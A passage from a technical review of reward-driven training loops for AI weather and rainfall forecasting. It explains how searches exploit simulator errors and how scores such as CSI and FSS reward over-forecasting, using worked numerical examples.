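- **More rounds than were useful.** Finding the point where over-optimisation begins requires training past it.
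- **A wider set of scores that were not the reward.** Squared error partly fills this role. For storms, though, the main SFP results contain only squared error and CSI, which was also the reward, and they don't include CSI at several intensities.
- **Frequency bias.** None of the three papers reports it. By contrast, *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* builds it into the reward at four rainfall thresholds, from 0.25 to 16 mm.
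- **Calibration after each round.** A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Repeated training on winners could make an ensemble too confident without harming its best member.

The SFP paper reports one test of probabilistic skill. Wu, Gao and colleagues made an ensemble from the beam search trajectories and calculated its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole ensemble with the outcome. SFP scored better on two datasets than both a point forecast and the diffusion model PreDiff. The result is useful, but it is a single measurement after training, and CRPS combines calibration with other aspects of forecast quality. The paper also describes one term of the CRPS formula as a penalty for a large spread between members, but the formula subtracts that term, so a larger spread improves the score if the members' average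 error stays the same.

No independent replication of BeamVQ or SFP appears to have been published. The closest follow-up is WeatherCraft, a global weather model that Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*. Four of the paper's eight authors also worked on the 2025 BeamVQ paper. The 2026 paper cites BeamVQ but doesn't compare WeatherCraft with it.

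WeatherCraft also uses the critical success index (CSI) as a reward, but it trains the model to make high-scoring sequences more probable instead of training it to copy the highest-scoring one. A penalty limits how far the model can move from the original. At test time, WeatherCraft doesn't use the reward to choose among forecasts, so the true outcome can't affect which forecast is evaluated.

Li and colleagues' gains were much smaller than SFP's, which raised SimVP-v2's CSI on storms by 0.13. Over 128 test forecasts, CSI rose from 0.55605 to 0.55979 for ocean heat extremes and by 0.00554 for lasting temperature extremes on land. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and the ocean test had limited room for improvement. Li and colleagues calculate that the ocean gain closed 7.38% of the gap to a run using recorded weather, which puts that run's CSI at only about 0.61. Still,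 the small gains fit the BeamVQ ablation, in which most of the improvement remained without self-training.

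## Simulator errors and how a search exploits them

In the BeamVQ ablation, beam search without self-training retained most of the improvement. Beam search runs the simulator for several steps, so the simulator's small errors can build up. In an ordinary rollout some of these errors cancel out, but a search can keep selecting the ones that raise the score.

### How errors grow in a rollout

Suppose a simulator adds an error of size e at every step, and the system multiplies any existing error by a factor a. After h steps, the total error is

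E = e(1 + a + a² + … + aʰ⁻¹)

With e = 1 and ten steps, the total is 6.5 if a is 0.9, 10 if a is 1, and 26 if a is 1.2. In chaotic systems such as storms and turbulence, small differences grow, so over short periods these systems resemble the last case.

The formula assumes that e stays constant, but it may rise during the rollout. A simulator learns from real states, but after a few steps its inputs contain its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues train BeamVQ's forecasting model to predict a single step from real data, so its training includes no flawed inputs.

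Rollouts can also fade. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, studied series in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus random noise. The simplest case is

xₜ₊₁ = ρxₜ + noise

where ρ is between −1 and 1, which keeps the series stable. The noise is unpredictable, so the best forecast h steps ahead is ρʰxₜ. This shrinks towards zero, the average of the series. The expected squared error is Var(x)(1 − ρ²ʰ), where Var(x) is the variance of the series. With ρ = 0.9, the forecast for ten steps ahead keeps only 35% of the starting value, and its error has risen from 19% of the variance after one step to 88%.

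Zhou and colleagues proved that every stable linear rollout collapses to the average in this way, even with the best possible predictor. In their 50-step test on simulated series, ordinary linear regression collapsed, and a simplified version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, collapsed sooner. For the best predictor, the error approaches a ceiling, the variance of the series, at an exponential rate, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as compounding exponentially.

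The best predictor's forecasts should fade this way, because the average has the lowest expected squared error once the starting state no longer carries useful information. The theorem doesn't cover weather models, which aren't linear, but training them on squared error can make storms fade in their forecasts for a similar reason.

### What the search adds

Suppose a storm's true intensity is constant. At each step, the simulator offers three candidates, which multiply the current intensity by 0.95, 1.00 or 1.05. These factors average 1.00, so the simulator is unbiased. If a program picks one at random each time, the average intensity after ten steps is exactly right, and a typical rollout is off by about 13%.

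A search that rewards intensity picks 1.05 every time. After ten steps the storm is 63% too strong (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and after 20 steps it is 165% too strong. Only one of the 59,049 possible ten-step sequences consists entirely of 1.05s, so random sampling would almost never produce it, but the search finds it by scoring 30 candidates. Picking the strongest of ten complete random rollouts would typically give a storm about 20% too strong, so most of the excess comes from selecting at every step.

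If the score compared the candidates with the observed storm, the search would pick 1.00 each time and the problem would disappear. This comparison is possible in training but not in a real forecast, when the outcome is unknown.

The same search can also improve a forecast. Suppose the simulator lets storms fade, and its three factors are 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. After ten steps, a random rollout is about 40% too weak on average, while a search for intensity picks 1.00 every time and gets the right answer. The loop's lower errors in 50-frame rollouts of shallow water are evidence against runaway growth in that test, but they don't show that the search would be safe with another simulator, because a search that corrects for fading storms will overshoot when the simulator is unbiased.

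Wu, Gao and colleagues write that the simulator's quality sets the upper bound for the planning stage. This is reasonable, but searching can also give worse results than not searching. In the first example, the average without a search was correct, and each further search step added 5% to the predicted storm.

### A search without probabilities

In language models, beam search normally sums the log-probabilities of the words, so an implausible word lowers the score of the whole sentence. BeamVQ's search has no such term, and Wang and colleagues rank sequences only by their total score. In the 2024 version, Wu, Shi and colleagues say the model assigns likelihood scores to candidates, but they give no formula for these and choose which candidates to keep by their physics scores. SFP also selects by reward alone.

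To see why this matters, suppose the simulator gave the factors 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05 probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5%. Ten steps at 1.05 would have a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, and a search for intensity would still choose them. One remedy would be to rank candidates by

S(ỹ) + λ log p(ỹ | x)

where λ determines how much a low probability counts against a candidate. But this requires probabilities, and BeamVQ's lookup of the nearest codebook entries supplies only distances.

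The search can move only a limited distance in one step because, with 1,024 entries and K = 10, it considers only the nearest 1% of the codebook. This limit is looser where entries cover the latent space more sparsely. The ten nearest entries may decode to almost the same map for common weather, but rare storms probably have fewer entries near them, so the tenth-nearest could decode to something quite different. The limit also applies to each step separately, so the search can still move in the same direction ten times.

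Wu, Gao and colleagues credit SFP with finding "high-reward, low-probability future states". The search measures reward but not probability, so it ranks a rare future and an impossible one equally if their rewards are the same.

### Model exploitation in reinforcement learning

Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning call this problem model exploitation. They train a policy inside a learned simulator because practice in the real environment is slow or expensive. The policy can then learn behaviour that earns a high reward only because the simulator is wrong.

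One early remedy was to keep the rollouts short. Janner and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which starts from states recorded in the real environment and simulates only k steps from each. They proved a lower bound on the policy's true return J, given its return Ĵ in these short rollouts. With the terms rearranged, it is

J ≥ Ĵ − (2r_max / (1 − γ)) × [γᵏε_π / (1 − γ) + kε_m]

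Here r_max is the largest possible reward, and γ is a number just below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. ε_m is the simulator's error per step, and ε_π is the distance between the current policy and the one that collected the data.

Going from k to k + 1 steps adds ε_m to the square bracket and removes γᵏε_π. The extra step therefore improves the bound only if ε_m is smaller than γᵏε_π. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.20 and ε_m = 0.19, the best length is six steps. If ε_m is above 0.20, the bound is best when the simulator isn't used at all.

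The term that justifies simulation here has no counterpart in weather forecasting. A robot's old data doesn't include what would have followed a new action, but forecasts don't change the weather, so the archive already contains the true outcome for each past input. By this argument alone, the best number of simulated steps would be zero. The generated futures in BeamVQ and SFP therefore need another justification, such as the small number of extreme events in the archive.

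Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) added an uncertainty penalty in model-based offline policy optimisation (MOPO). "Offline" means that the policy learns from a fixed dataset, with no new experience to correct it. MOPO replaces the reward r for taking action a in state s with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates the simulator's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the policy's true return is at least as high as its penalised return in the simulator. In the storm example, a search for intensity would pick 1.00 if the penalty on 1.05 were larger than the 5% gain.

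Estimating u is the hard part. Yu, Thomas and colleagues trained several simulators and used the largest uncertainty that any of them predicted for its own output. This doesn't work if all the simulators make the same error and predict low uncertainty for it. AI weather models may have this problem. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that AI models tend to make errors on the same record-breaking events, perhaps because they learned from the same data.

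*Bootstrapped Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop closer to BeamVQ's. The model predicts states, actions and rewards, and trains partly on trajectories it has generated. It keeps those with the highest average log-probability, so it selects for plausibility rather than reward. Across nine datasets of simulated walking and running, the average score rose from 70.1 to 81.9, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. Extra training on the real data, with the same number of steps, gave 69.4.

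Even with this cautious selection, Wang, Zhao and colleagues got the best results when the model generated only the last step of each trajectory. Scores fell when the model started to use its own trajectories too early or used too many of them. The researchers attribute both declines to accumulating errors.

*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reliability-Guaranteed Sequence Modeling* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines a limit on rollout length with an uncertainty penalty. The method stops generating a trajectory when its estimated cumulative error exceeds a threshold α. Until then, it subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to that error. The true error is unknown, so the method uses the reconstruction error of a network trained to compress and reconstruct the real data. The threshold is the largest such error in the real data. This method can detect steps that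 look unlike the real data, but it can miss errors in steps that look similar to it.

They also prove that the resulting policy's return is within Cαβ of the best possible return, where C is a constant and β is the strength of the penalty. The bound is little help in choosing β because, taken literally, it implies that having no penalty (β = 0) would eliminate the gap.

The program also steers its trajectories towards high rewards. He and colleagues found that generated states outside the range of the real data had much higher estimated values than the real states. This could be a useful discovery or model exploitation, but tests in the benchmark's actual environment suggest it was useful. Adding the generated data raised the scores of an existing algorithm, BCQ, from 33.3 to 99.3 on a hopping task and from 16.8 to 70.3 on a walking task. MOPO scored 68.5 and 40.3 on the same tasks. For a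 forecasting loop, the equivalent check is to compare the forecasts with observations that the search did not use.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Wang and colleagues also say that BeamVQ makes it possible to explore rare phenomena "beyond the original dataset". Their evidence is the marine heatwave test, but they say such heatwaves happen one to three times a year, so the training data probably included many of them. Better forecasts of uncommon events are valuable, but they aren't evidence of how well BeamVQ forecasts events stronger than any in the data.

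A search can easily produce an unprecedented storm by picking 1.05 often enough. Whether that storm is physically possible depends on how well the simulator generalises to storms unlike any in its training data.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether the weather model FourCastNet could forecast cyclones stronger than those in its training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, so the researchers removed every training sample in which sea-level pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which excluded nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. They then used the model to forecast 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

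Versions trained on all the data, or on a random subset of the same reduced size, forecast these storms fairly well. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When started from a storm stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. It forecast ordinary weather about as well as the other versions, so a test on average weather would not have revealed the problem.

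A few of its forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but Sun and colleagues found that these had become numerically unstable and eventually blew up. The researchers didn't run a search, but a search that rewarded low pressure would probably have ranked these failed forecasts first. A self-training loop could then have used them as labels.

Checking whether the forecasts were physically consistent might not have helped. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, wind and pressure in a cyclone are approximately in balance. The forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre even when the model had trained on all the data, so a simple pass-or-fail test for balance would have rejected good forecasts along with bad ones.

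The model did better when strong storms were missing from only one ocean basin. For 3 of 13 storms in the Western Pacific, the version trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as the full model. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar case, in which the AI model GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* treats that event as an example of a model applying what it learned from one region to another. A loop might therefore generate a realistic event new to one place if the training data contains similar events elsewhere.

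Zhang and colleagues compared how well GraphCast, two other AI models and the European weather centre's physics-based model forecast record-breaking local heat, cold and wind. The AI models were mostly better on all weather combined, but the physics-based model was better on records at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap.

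Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, dispute the conclusion that AI models can't extrapolate. The models in that comparison produce point forecasts, which approximate the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 40 °C, and the record is 39. A forecast of 38 is the correct average, but it is two degrees too low whenever the temperature breaks the record.

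Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by also examining cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record. The physics-based model still did better in those cases. But Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the ranking of such models can reverse when only the dataset used as the truth changes.

They then tested four AI ensembles on records set in 2022. The ensembles beat the European centre's physics-based ensemble on heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin. Their advantage for wind shrank as margins and lead times increased. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also finds an advantage for record heat, but it doesn't rule out limits on extrapolation. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) finds, in a test on 178 tropical cyclones, that two operational AI models had a larger advantage over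 the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than globally.

These results are compatible with the FourCastNet experiment. A local heat record may be only slightly above the old one, and the training data contains hotter weather from other places. A model that forecasts a Category 5 cyclone without having trained on any strong cyclone has to extrapolate much further.

They also don't carry over directly to BeamVQ. The ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested learn a distribution of outcomes, so the share of members that break a record estimates the probability of breaking it. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes ensembles of up to 1,000 members, which capture rare events better than the usual 50. If three of the 1,000 members contain an extreme storm, the estimated probability is 0.3%. A search for extreme storms might find the same storm with less computation,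 but it would not estimate the storm's probability.

Searching for extremes can still be useful when the aim isn't to forecast. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to Hurricane Fiona's initial conditions that would make a weather model predict a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012. The resulting storm had a minimum pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as synthetic training data and for emergency planning, where a plausible scenario is helpful even if its probability is unknown. A forecasting model trained on them would need some indication of how rare they are, or it could learn to predict them too often.

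Researchers could test whether BeamVQ or SFP can go beyond its data by withholding the strongest events from both the simulator and the forecasting model, running the loop, and comparing its forecasts with what happened. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) uses this design for a rainfall generator, withholding 96 extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. The BeamVQ and SFP papers report no such test.

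## Forecast scores as rewards

Comparing candidates with the observation stops a search for intensity from overshooting during training, but a model can still get worse in ways the score doesn't measure, even as its score improves.

### Labels chosen with and without the outcome

Suppose the storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B, and the simulator generates many varied candidates, including a good version of each storm. Scoring the candidates against observations selects the storm over A on days when it hit A and the storm over B on the other days. Each is selected equally often, so training on them with squared error pulls the forecast towards their average, (5, 5), which is the same forecast that ordinary training on the observations would have produced.

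A score that doesn't use observations selects the same label on both kinds of day. If it ranks the storm over B slightly higher, perhaps because that candidate's total rainfall is closer to the expected amount, the label is always (0, 10). The model then learns to forecast rain at B with certainty. Its expected squared error is twice that of the blurred forecast, and further training reinforces the mistake because every label is the same.

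More generally, a model trained on squared error moves towards the average label for each input x. With enough varied candidates, that average is:

- **Observation-based score:** approximately E[y | x], the average of the possible outcomes, provided that only the true outcome gets the highest score.
- **Observation-free score:** the candidate with the largest S(ỹ), whatever the outcome y was.

Adding candidates brings an observation-based label closer to what happened, but it brings an observation-free label closer to the maximum of S, which may be useless as a forecast. For example, a velocity field that is zero everywhere has zero divergence, so it gets the best possible score for conserving mass.

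Observation-free labels are therefore riskier than observation-based ones. Their errors also tend to be in the same direction every time, whereas the errors of observation-based labels vary with the outcome and can partly cancel out. Observation-free checks can still be useful for rejecting impossible candidates before an observation-based score ranks the rest. Keeping the observations in the loss, as both versions of BeamVQ do, also limits the harm from observation-free labels.

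Observation-based labels have a less obvious weakness. A candidate that matched the outcome perfectly would add nothing to the archive, so anything it adds must come from differences between the two. If the best candidate matches the outcome on everything the score measures, the remaining differences are unchecked. They could be helpful, for instance if the candidate leaves out radar noise that no model could predict, but they could also be simulator errors.

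Suppose 10 mm/h of rain fell on A and none on B, and the score is CSI with a threshold of 5 mm/h. The candidates (6, 4), (10, 0) and (60, 4) all have a CSI of 1, so the amount of rain in the label depends on the simulator and on how the program breaks ties.

### How CSI rewards over-forecasting

Using several thresholds would narrow the range of amounts, but CSI also favours forecasting events too often. Suppose a forecaster is deciding whether to add one more cell to a heavy-rain warning. H, M and F are the expected numbers of hits, misses and false alarms so far, and p is the probability of heavy rain in the extra cell. Adding the cell turns p expected misses into hits and adds 1 − p expected false alarms, so the new score is

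CSI′ = (H + p) / (H + M + F + 1 − p)

This is higher than the old score, H / (H + M + F), if

p(H + M + F) > (1 − p)H

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)(H + M + F) gives

p / (1 − p) > CSI

Warning of heavy rain in another cell therefore raises the expected CSI whenever the odds of heavy rain there exceed the current CSI. The threshold probability is CSI / (1 + CSI), which is at most 50% because CSI is at most 1. It is 33% when CSI is 0.5, and 15% when CSI is 0.174, the Dutch network's improved score for rain of at least 10 mm/h. So the incentive to over-forecast is strongest for events that are hard to predict, such as heavy rain.

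For example, suppose that out of 100 cells, 20 have a 60% chance of heavy rain, 40 have a 30% chance and 40 have a 5% chance. On average, 12 + 12 + 2 = 26 cells will have heavy rain. These are the expected results of five possible forecasts:

| Cells with a warning | Hits | Misses | False alarms | CSI | Frequency bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 60% cells | 12 | 14 | 8 | 0.353 | 0.77 |
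| The 60% cells and six of the 30% cells | 13.8 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.361 | 1.00 |
| All the 60% and 30% cells | 24 | 2 | 36 | 0.387 | 2.31 |
| Every cell | 26 | 0 | 74 | 0.260 | 3.85 |
| A random draw from the true probabilities | 10.9 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 0.265 | 1.00 |

The 30% cells have odds of 0.43, which is above the current CSI of 0.353, so adding them to the warning raises CSI to 0.387. The forecast then shows heavy rain 2.31 times as often as it occurs. The 5% cells have odds of 0.05, which is below the new CSI, so adding them would lower the score.

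The random draw is what a perfect generative model would produce. It has the right amount of heavy rain, but its CSI is barely higher than that of a warning for every cell. Training that maximises CSI would therefore pull even a perfect model away from realistic futures. (The table divides expected counts by one another, which is close to the average CSI when the score pools many cells.)

Correcting this incentive lowers CSI only slightly. Warning of heavy rain in the 26 cells where it is most likely brings the frequency bias to 1 and leaves CSI 0.026 below its maximum. In this example, that forecast would score highest if the reward were CSI minus 0.04 times the absolute difference between the frequency bias and 1.

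The same rule applies when a loop picks candidates after the outcome is known, except that p is then the share of the extra cells where heavy rain fell. Suppose a storm covered ten cells. A candidate of the right size but slightly misplaced covers four of them, so it has four hits, six misses and six false alarms, and a CSI of 0.25. A candidate twice as large covers eight of them and has a CSI of 8/22, or 0.36, so the loop would train on this one even though its storm is too large.

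A candidate that matched the storm exactly would beat both, so the problem is worst when there are few candidates or all of them are displaced. BeamVQ and SFP choose among five or ten candidates.

### Storms in the wrong place

Squared error has the opposite tendency. If a storm drops 10 mm/h on A and the forecast puts it over B, the squared error is 100 at A for the missing rain and 100 at B for rain that didn't fall. A forecast of no rain has a total error of only 100. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a realistic storm in the wrong place counts as two mistakes. A loop that selects forecasts by squared error therefore tends to select weak or blurred storms unless one of its candidates puts the storm in nearly the right place.

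The fractions skill score (FSS) reduces this penalty by comparing neighbourhoods instead of single cells. For each cell i, fᵢ is the share of the surrounding cells in which the forecast rain exceeds a threshold, and oᵢ is the share in which the observed rain does. The score is

FSS = 1 − Σ(fᵢ − oᵢ)² / Σ(fᵢ² + oᵢ²)

A storm forecast a few kilometres out of place still scores well on FSS if the neighbourhood is 25 km wide. But FSS also rewards over-forecasting. If each neighbourhood is a single cell, FSS reduces to 2H / (2H + M + F), which equals 2CSI / (1 + CSI), so it ranks forecasts in the same order as CSI.

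Larger neighbourhoods don't entirely remove the incentive to over-forecast. Suppose heavy rain is equally likely to cover 40% of a neighbourhood or none of it. The average coverage is 20%, but over many such cases the forecast with the highest FSS covers 28% (the square root of the average squared coverage), which gives it a frequency bias of 1.4.

The energy spectrum shows how much of the variation in a map is at large and small scales, so it can reveal blur but not displacement. Apart from effects at the edges, shifting a whole map sideways leaves its spectrum unchanged, so a storm over A has the same spectrum as the same storm over B.

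*Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* reports that the US weather service's high-resolution physical model reproduced the structure and eye of Hurricane Milton in 2024 but put the eye in the wrong place, especially at longer lead times. A reward based on the spectrum would have penalised this error very little, so even a score that compares the candidate's spectrum with the observed one can produce labels with almost no information about where the rain fell.

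Structural similarity (SSIM) depends on location, through the covariance between the two images, but it is weak at judging the amount of rain. Without the small constants in its formula, a forecast with either double or half the observed rain in every cell scores 0.64. Squared error penalises the doubled forecast four times as heavily as the halved one. Replacing squared error with SSIM therefore weakens the penalty for forecasting too much rain.

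### Scores for probabilities

Forecasters can give a probability for each cell instead of a yes or no, and score it with a proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery set out the general theory in 2007.

The simplest example is the Brier score, (q − o)², where q is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

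p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the other term is zero only when q = p, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse.

In the 100-cell example, reporting the true probabilities gives an average Brier score of 0.151. If a warning counts as a probability of 100% and no warning as 0%, warning only the 60% cells scores 0.22, and warning the 30% cells as well scores 0.38. Lower Brier scores are better, so the Brier score ranks these two warnings in the opposite order to CSI.

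The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to amounts of rain by adding up the Brier score over every possible threshold z:

CRPS = ∫ (P(rain ≤ z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observed amount y is at most z, and 0 otherwise. A forecast that gives town A a 50% chance of 10 mm/h and a 50% chance of none has a CRPS of 2.5 mm/h whichever happens. A forecast of any single amount between 0 and 10 mm/h has a CRPS that averages 5 mm/h over the two outcomes.

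CRPS would lose this advantage in a loop that scores candidates one at a time. *Global probabilistic forecasting of air pollution* (2026), which uses CRPS to evaluate ensembles, notes that CRPS equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. The loop would therefore rank candidates by absolute error, which has no term for spread. If a town has a 30% chance of a storm, the single forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is no rain.

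To reward honest probabilities, training has to score a group of forecasts together. Li and colleagues trained one version of WeatherCraft this way, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of pairs of forecasts.

Another problem is that a strictly proper score applied to each cell separately can't guarantee that the whole map is realistic. For example, a storm might be certain to hit one of two towns, but not both. An ensemble with the members (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each town a 50% chance of rain, and so does one with the members (10, 10) and (0, 0). Both have the same average CRPS over the towns, but no member of the second ensemble has rain in just one town.

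Proper scores also stop being proper if evaluators apply them only to cases where an extreme event happened. Suppose heavy rain has a 30% chance each day. On the days when it falls, an honest forecast of 30% has a Brier score of 0.49, while a forecaster who always says 100% has a perfect score of 0. Over all days, the honest forecaster averages 0.21 and the exaggerator 0.70. Sebastian Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because public attention tends to focus on forecasts of disasters that happened.

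Researchers who want better forecasts of extremes could easily create the same incentive by running a training loop only on past storms. They can avoid it by scoring all days and giving more weight to high thresholds in the CRPS integral, which keeps the score proper. Testing on the most extreme outcomes is still informative, but it needs to be paired with a test on the most extreme forecasts, like the check Zhang and colleagues made on forecasts that exceeded the record.

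### When a nearly flat forecast is right

A forecast can look too smooth because the model is poor or because little about the future is predictable. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the difference in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, using hourly returns for 1,000 US shares. A network trained on squared error produced forecasts whose spread across the shares was only 2.7% of the spread in actual returns, and whose correlation with those returns was 0.046.

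They then trained the same network only to maximise that correlation, which measures how well the forecasts ranked the shares within each hour. The correlation rose to 0.124, but the spread of the forecasts grew to 25 times that of the actual returns. Multiplying every forecast by 25 doesn't change the correlation, so the reward did nothing to keep the forecasts at a realistic scale.

Wan and colleagues show that when forecasts centred on zero are optimally rescaled, their spread divided by the spread of the outcomes equals the size of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. This ratio can't exceed the square root of the predictable fraction of the variance. If 1% of the variance is predictable, even the best possible point forecast has only 10% of the outcomes' spread. The share forecasts were somewhat too flat, but most of their flatness was appropriate.

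The same pattern appeared across 97 public forecasting benchmarks. Two pretrained models kept about three quarters of the true spread on benchmarks where simple methods could explain at least 30% of the variance. They kept less than 6% of it where those methods explained under 5% of the variance. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because only six benchmarks were in that second group and simple methods may miss some patterns.

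This complicates the case for using sharpness as a reward in BeamVQ or SFP. A reward for variation can restore a storm that averaging has blurred, but it can't provide the missing information about where the storm will go.

When the reward leaves out scale, it doesn't determine the spread of the forecasts, which can end up too small as well as too large. On changes in trading volume, which are easier to predict, training on correlation alone produced forecasts with 23% of the true spread, compared with 39% for squared error.

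Combining the two objectives largely solved the problem for share returns. With equal weights on squared error and correlation, the correlation was 0.126 and the forecasts' spread was 1.8 times that of the actual returns. In a slightly different version, reducing the weight on correlation to 0.1 kept almost the same correlation and reduced the spread to 87.5% of that of the actual returns. A small weight on correlation gave most of the benefit, and larger weights mainly added error.

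### Rewards that combine several scores

Recent forecasting systems combine scores in a similar way. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* describes the most complete example, FitzRoy, Apple's system for forecasting rain in the continental United States up to 24 hours ahead. FitzRoy first learns to generate rain maps from past data. During reinforcement learning, it generates ten forecasts per input, and training raises the probability of those that better match the observed rain, without using the forecasts as pseudo-labels.

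The reward combines FSS with frequency bias, weighted 0.9 and 0.1 for hourly rain totals and 0.8 and 0.2 for rain rates. The four rain thresholds, 0.25, 2, 8 and 16 mm, have weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1 for rain rates and 3, 1, 1 and 0 for hourly totals, so the reward for hourly totals excludes the heaviest category.

Two other terms restrain the training. One penalises the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution has moved from the one it had before reinforcement learning. The other trains the model to reproduce the observed rain map, so the data still have some direct influence. This second term has a weight of 0.0001, compared with 10 for the reward term, though the terms may differ in size before weighting.

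Reinforcement learning improved FitzRoy's skill more than any other component the researchers tested. CSI and FSS rose throughout the 24 hours, especially for heavier rain. They also rose at rain thresholds and neighbourhood sizes that weren't in the reward, where some gains were larger. This is good evidence that the model didn't just learn to cross the rewarded thresholds. Its energy spectrum also stayed close to the observed one.

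FitzRoy still slightly over-predicts heavy rain. This could reflect the incentive in FSS or the missing weight at 16 mm. However, frequency bias was low both with and without reinforcement learning, so the reward may not be the cause.

In their case study of the 2025 Texas floods, the researchers argue that over-predicting an extreme event is better than under-predicting it. This is reasonable for emergency warnings, but it is a judgement about which mistake does more harm. Calibrated probabilities would let each user make that judgement for themselves. For example, a summer camp on a riverbank should act on a smaller chance of flooding than a warehouse on a hill.

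FitzRoy's rain probabilities are well calibrated, but they come from a separate part of the network that is trained before the reinforcement learning stage. Their calibration therefore doesn't show whether the generated rain maps still cover the full range of possible outcomes after that stage.

SynCast addresses a conflict between the false alarm ratio and CSI by training first to reduce false alarms and then to improve CSI. The false alarm ratio favours issuing few warnings. In the 100-cell example, the ratio is 40% if the forecaster warns only in the 60% cells. Adding the 30% cells raises it to 60%, even though CSI improves.

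On the storm dataset SEVIR, Xu and colleagues reduced the average false alarm ratio from 0.526 to 0.505 and raised average CSI from 0.242 to 0.251. Most of this improvement didn't depend on the constraint that protects the earlier progress on false alarms. Without the constraint, CSI was still 0.251 and the false alarm ratio was 0.511.

If we treat those averages as scores at a single threshold, the frequency bias is roughly 0.70 before training and 0.68 after. SynCast probably still forecasts rain too rarely on this dataset, so its higher CSI doesn't seem to come from over-forecasting.

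The conflict persisted in DiffCast, another rain model. When Xu and colleagues trained it the same way, its false alarm ratio on SEVIR improved from 0.601 to 0.570, but its CSI worsened from 0.235 to 0.229. DiffCast's candidates differed least from one another, and the researchers found that models with more varied candidates gained more CSI. Choosing candidates that ranked near the top on both scores was less effective than using a separate set of pairs for each score, partly because few candidates did well on both.

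FAKER-Air forecasts air pollution in East Asia up to five days ahead. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Long Horizon Air Quality Forecasting via Group-Relative Policy Optimization*, train it with separate rewards for four classes of air quality, from good to very bad. The method generates a group of forecasts for each input and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. They want the rewards to reflect that some errors do more harm than others, because missing a severe episode endangers people's health, while repeated false alarms lead people to ignore warnings.

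Kang and colleagues report that their method cut the false alarm rate by 47.3% compared with ordinary supervised training, while achieving a competitive F1 score (a measure that combines hits, misses and false alarms). In their conference slides, they say the method removes false alarms while "strictly preserving high-pollution cores".

The results for individual classes are less favourable. Wizwand's *Air Quality Forecasting on East Asian air quality PM2.5 2023 (test)*, a benchmark site's copy of the results for fine particles, contains these figures, all in percent:

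| Measure | Supervised training | With reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarm rate | 32.86 | 17.32 |
| CSI, good air | 23.81 | 34.16 |
| CSI, moderate air | 31.40 | 28.95 |
| CSI, bad air | 28.97 | 26.42 |
| CSI, very bad air | 21.34 | 17.63 |
| Average CSI | 26.38 | 26.79 |

The fall in the false alarm rate matches the reported 47.3%, which suggests the site copied the results correctly. CSI improved only for good air and fell most for very bad air, where misses are most dangerous. Since false alarms became less common, the most likely explanation is that the model now predicts clean air more often and misses more pollution. Some of the fall in CSI could also come from the model confusing bad air with very bad air.

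The average CSI rose slightly, so this change would not have been visible from the average alone. For coarser particles, Wizwand's *Air Quality Forecasting on East Asian air quality PM10 2023 (test)* shows the same pattern in every class, but the average fell from 29.02% to 28.07%. Separate rewards for each class therefore didn't prevent a trade-off between classes.

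## Choosing the top-scoring candidate

Even a score with no built-in preference for heavy rain will tend to overrate the candidate that comes first. Each candidate's score can be written as

S = Q + E

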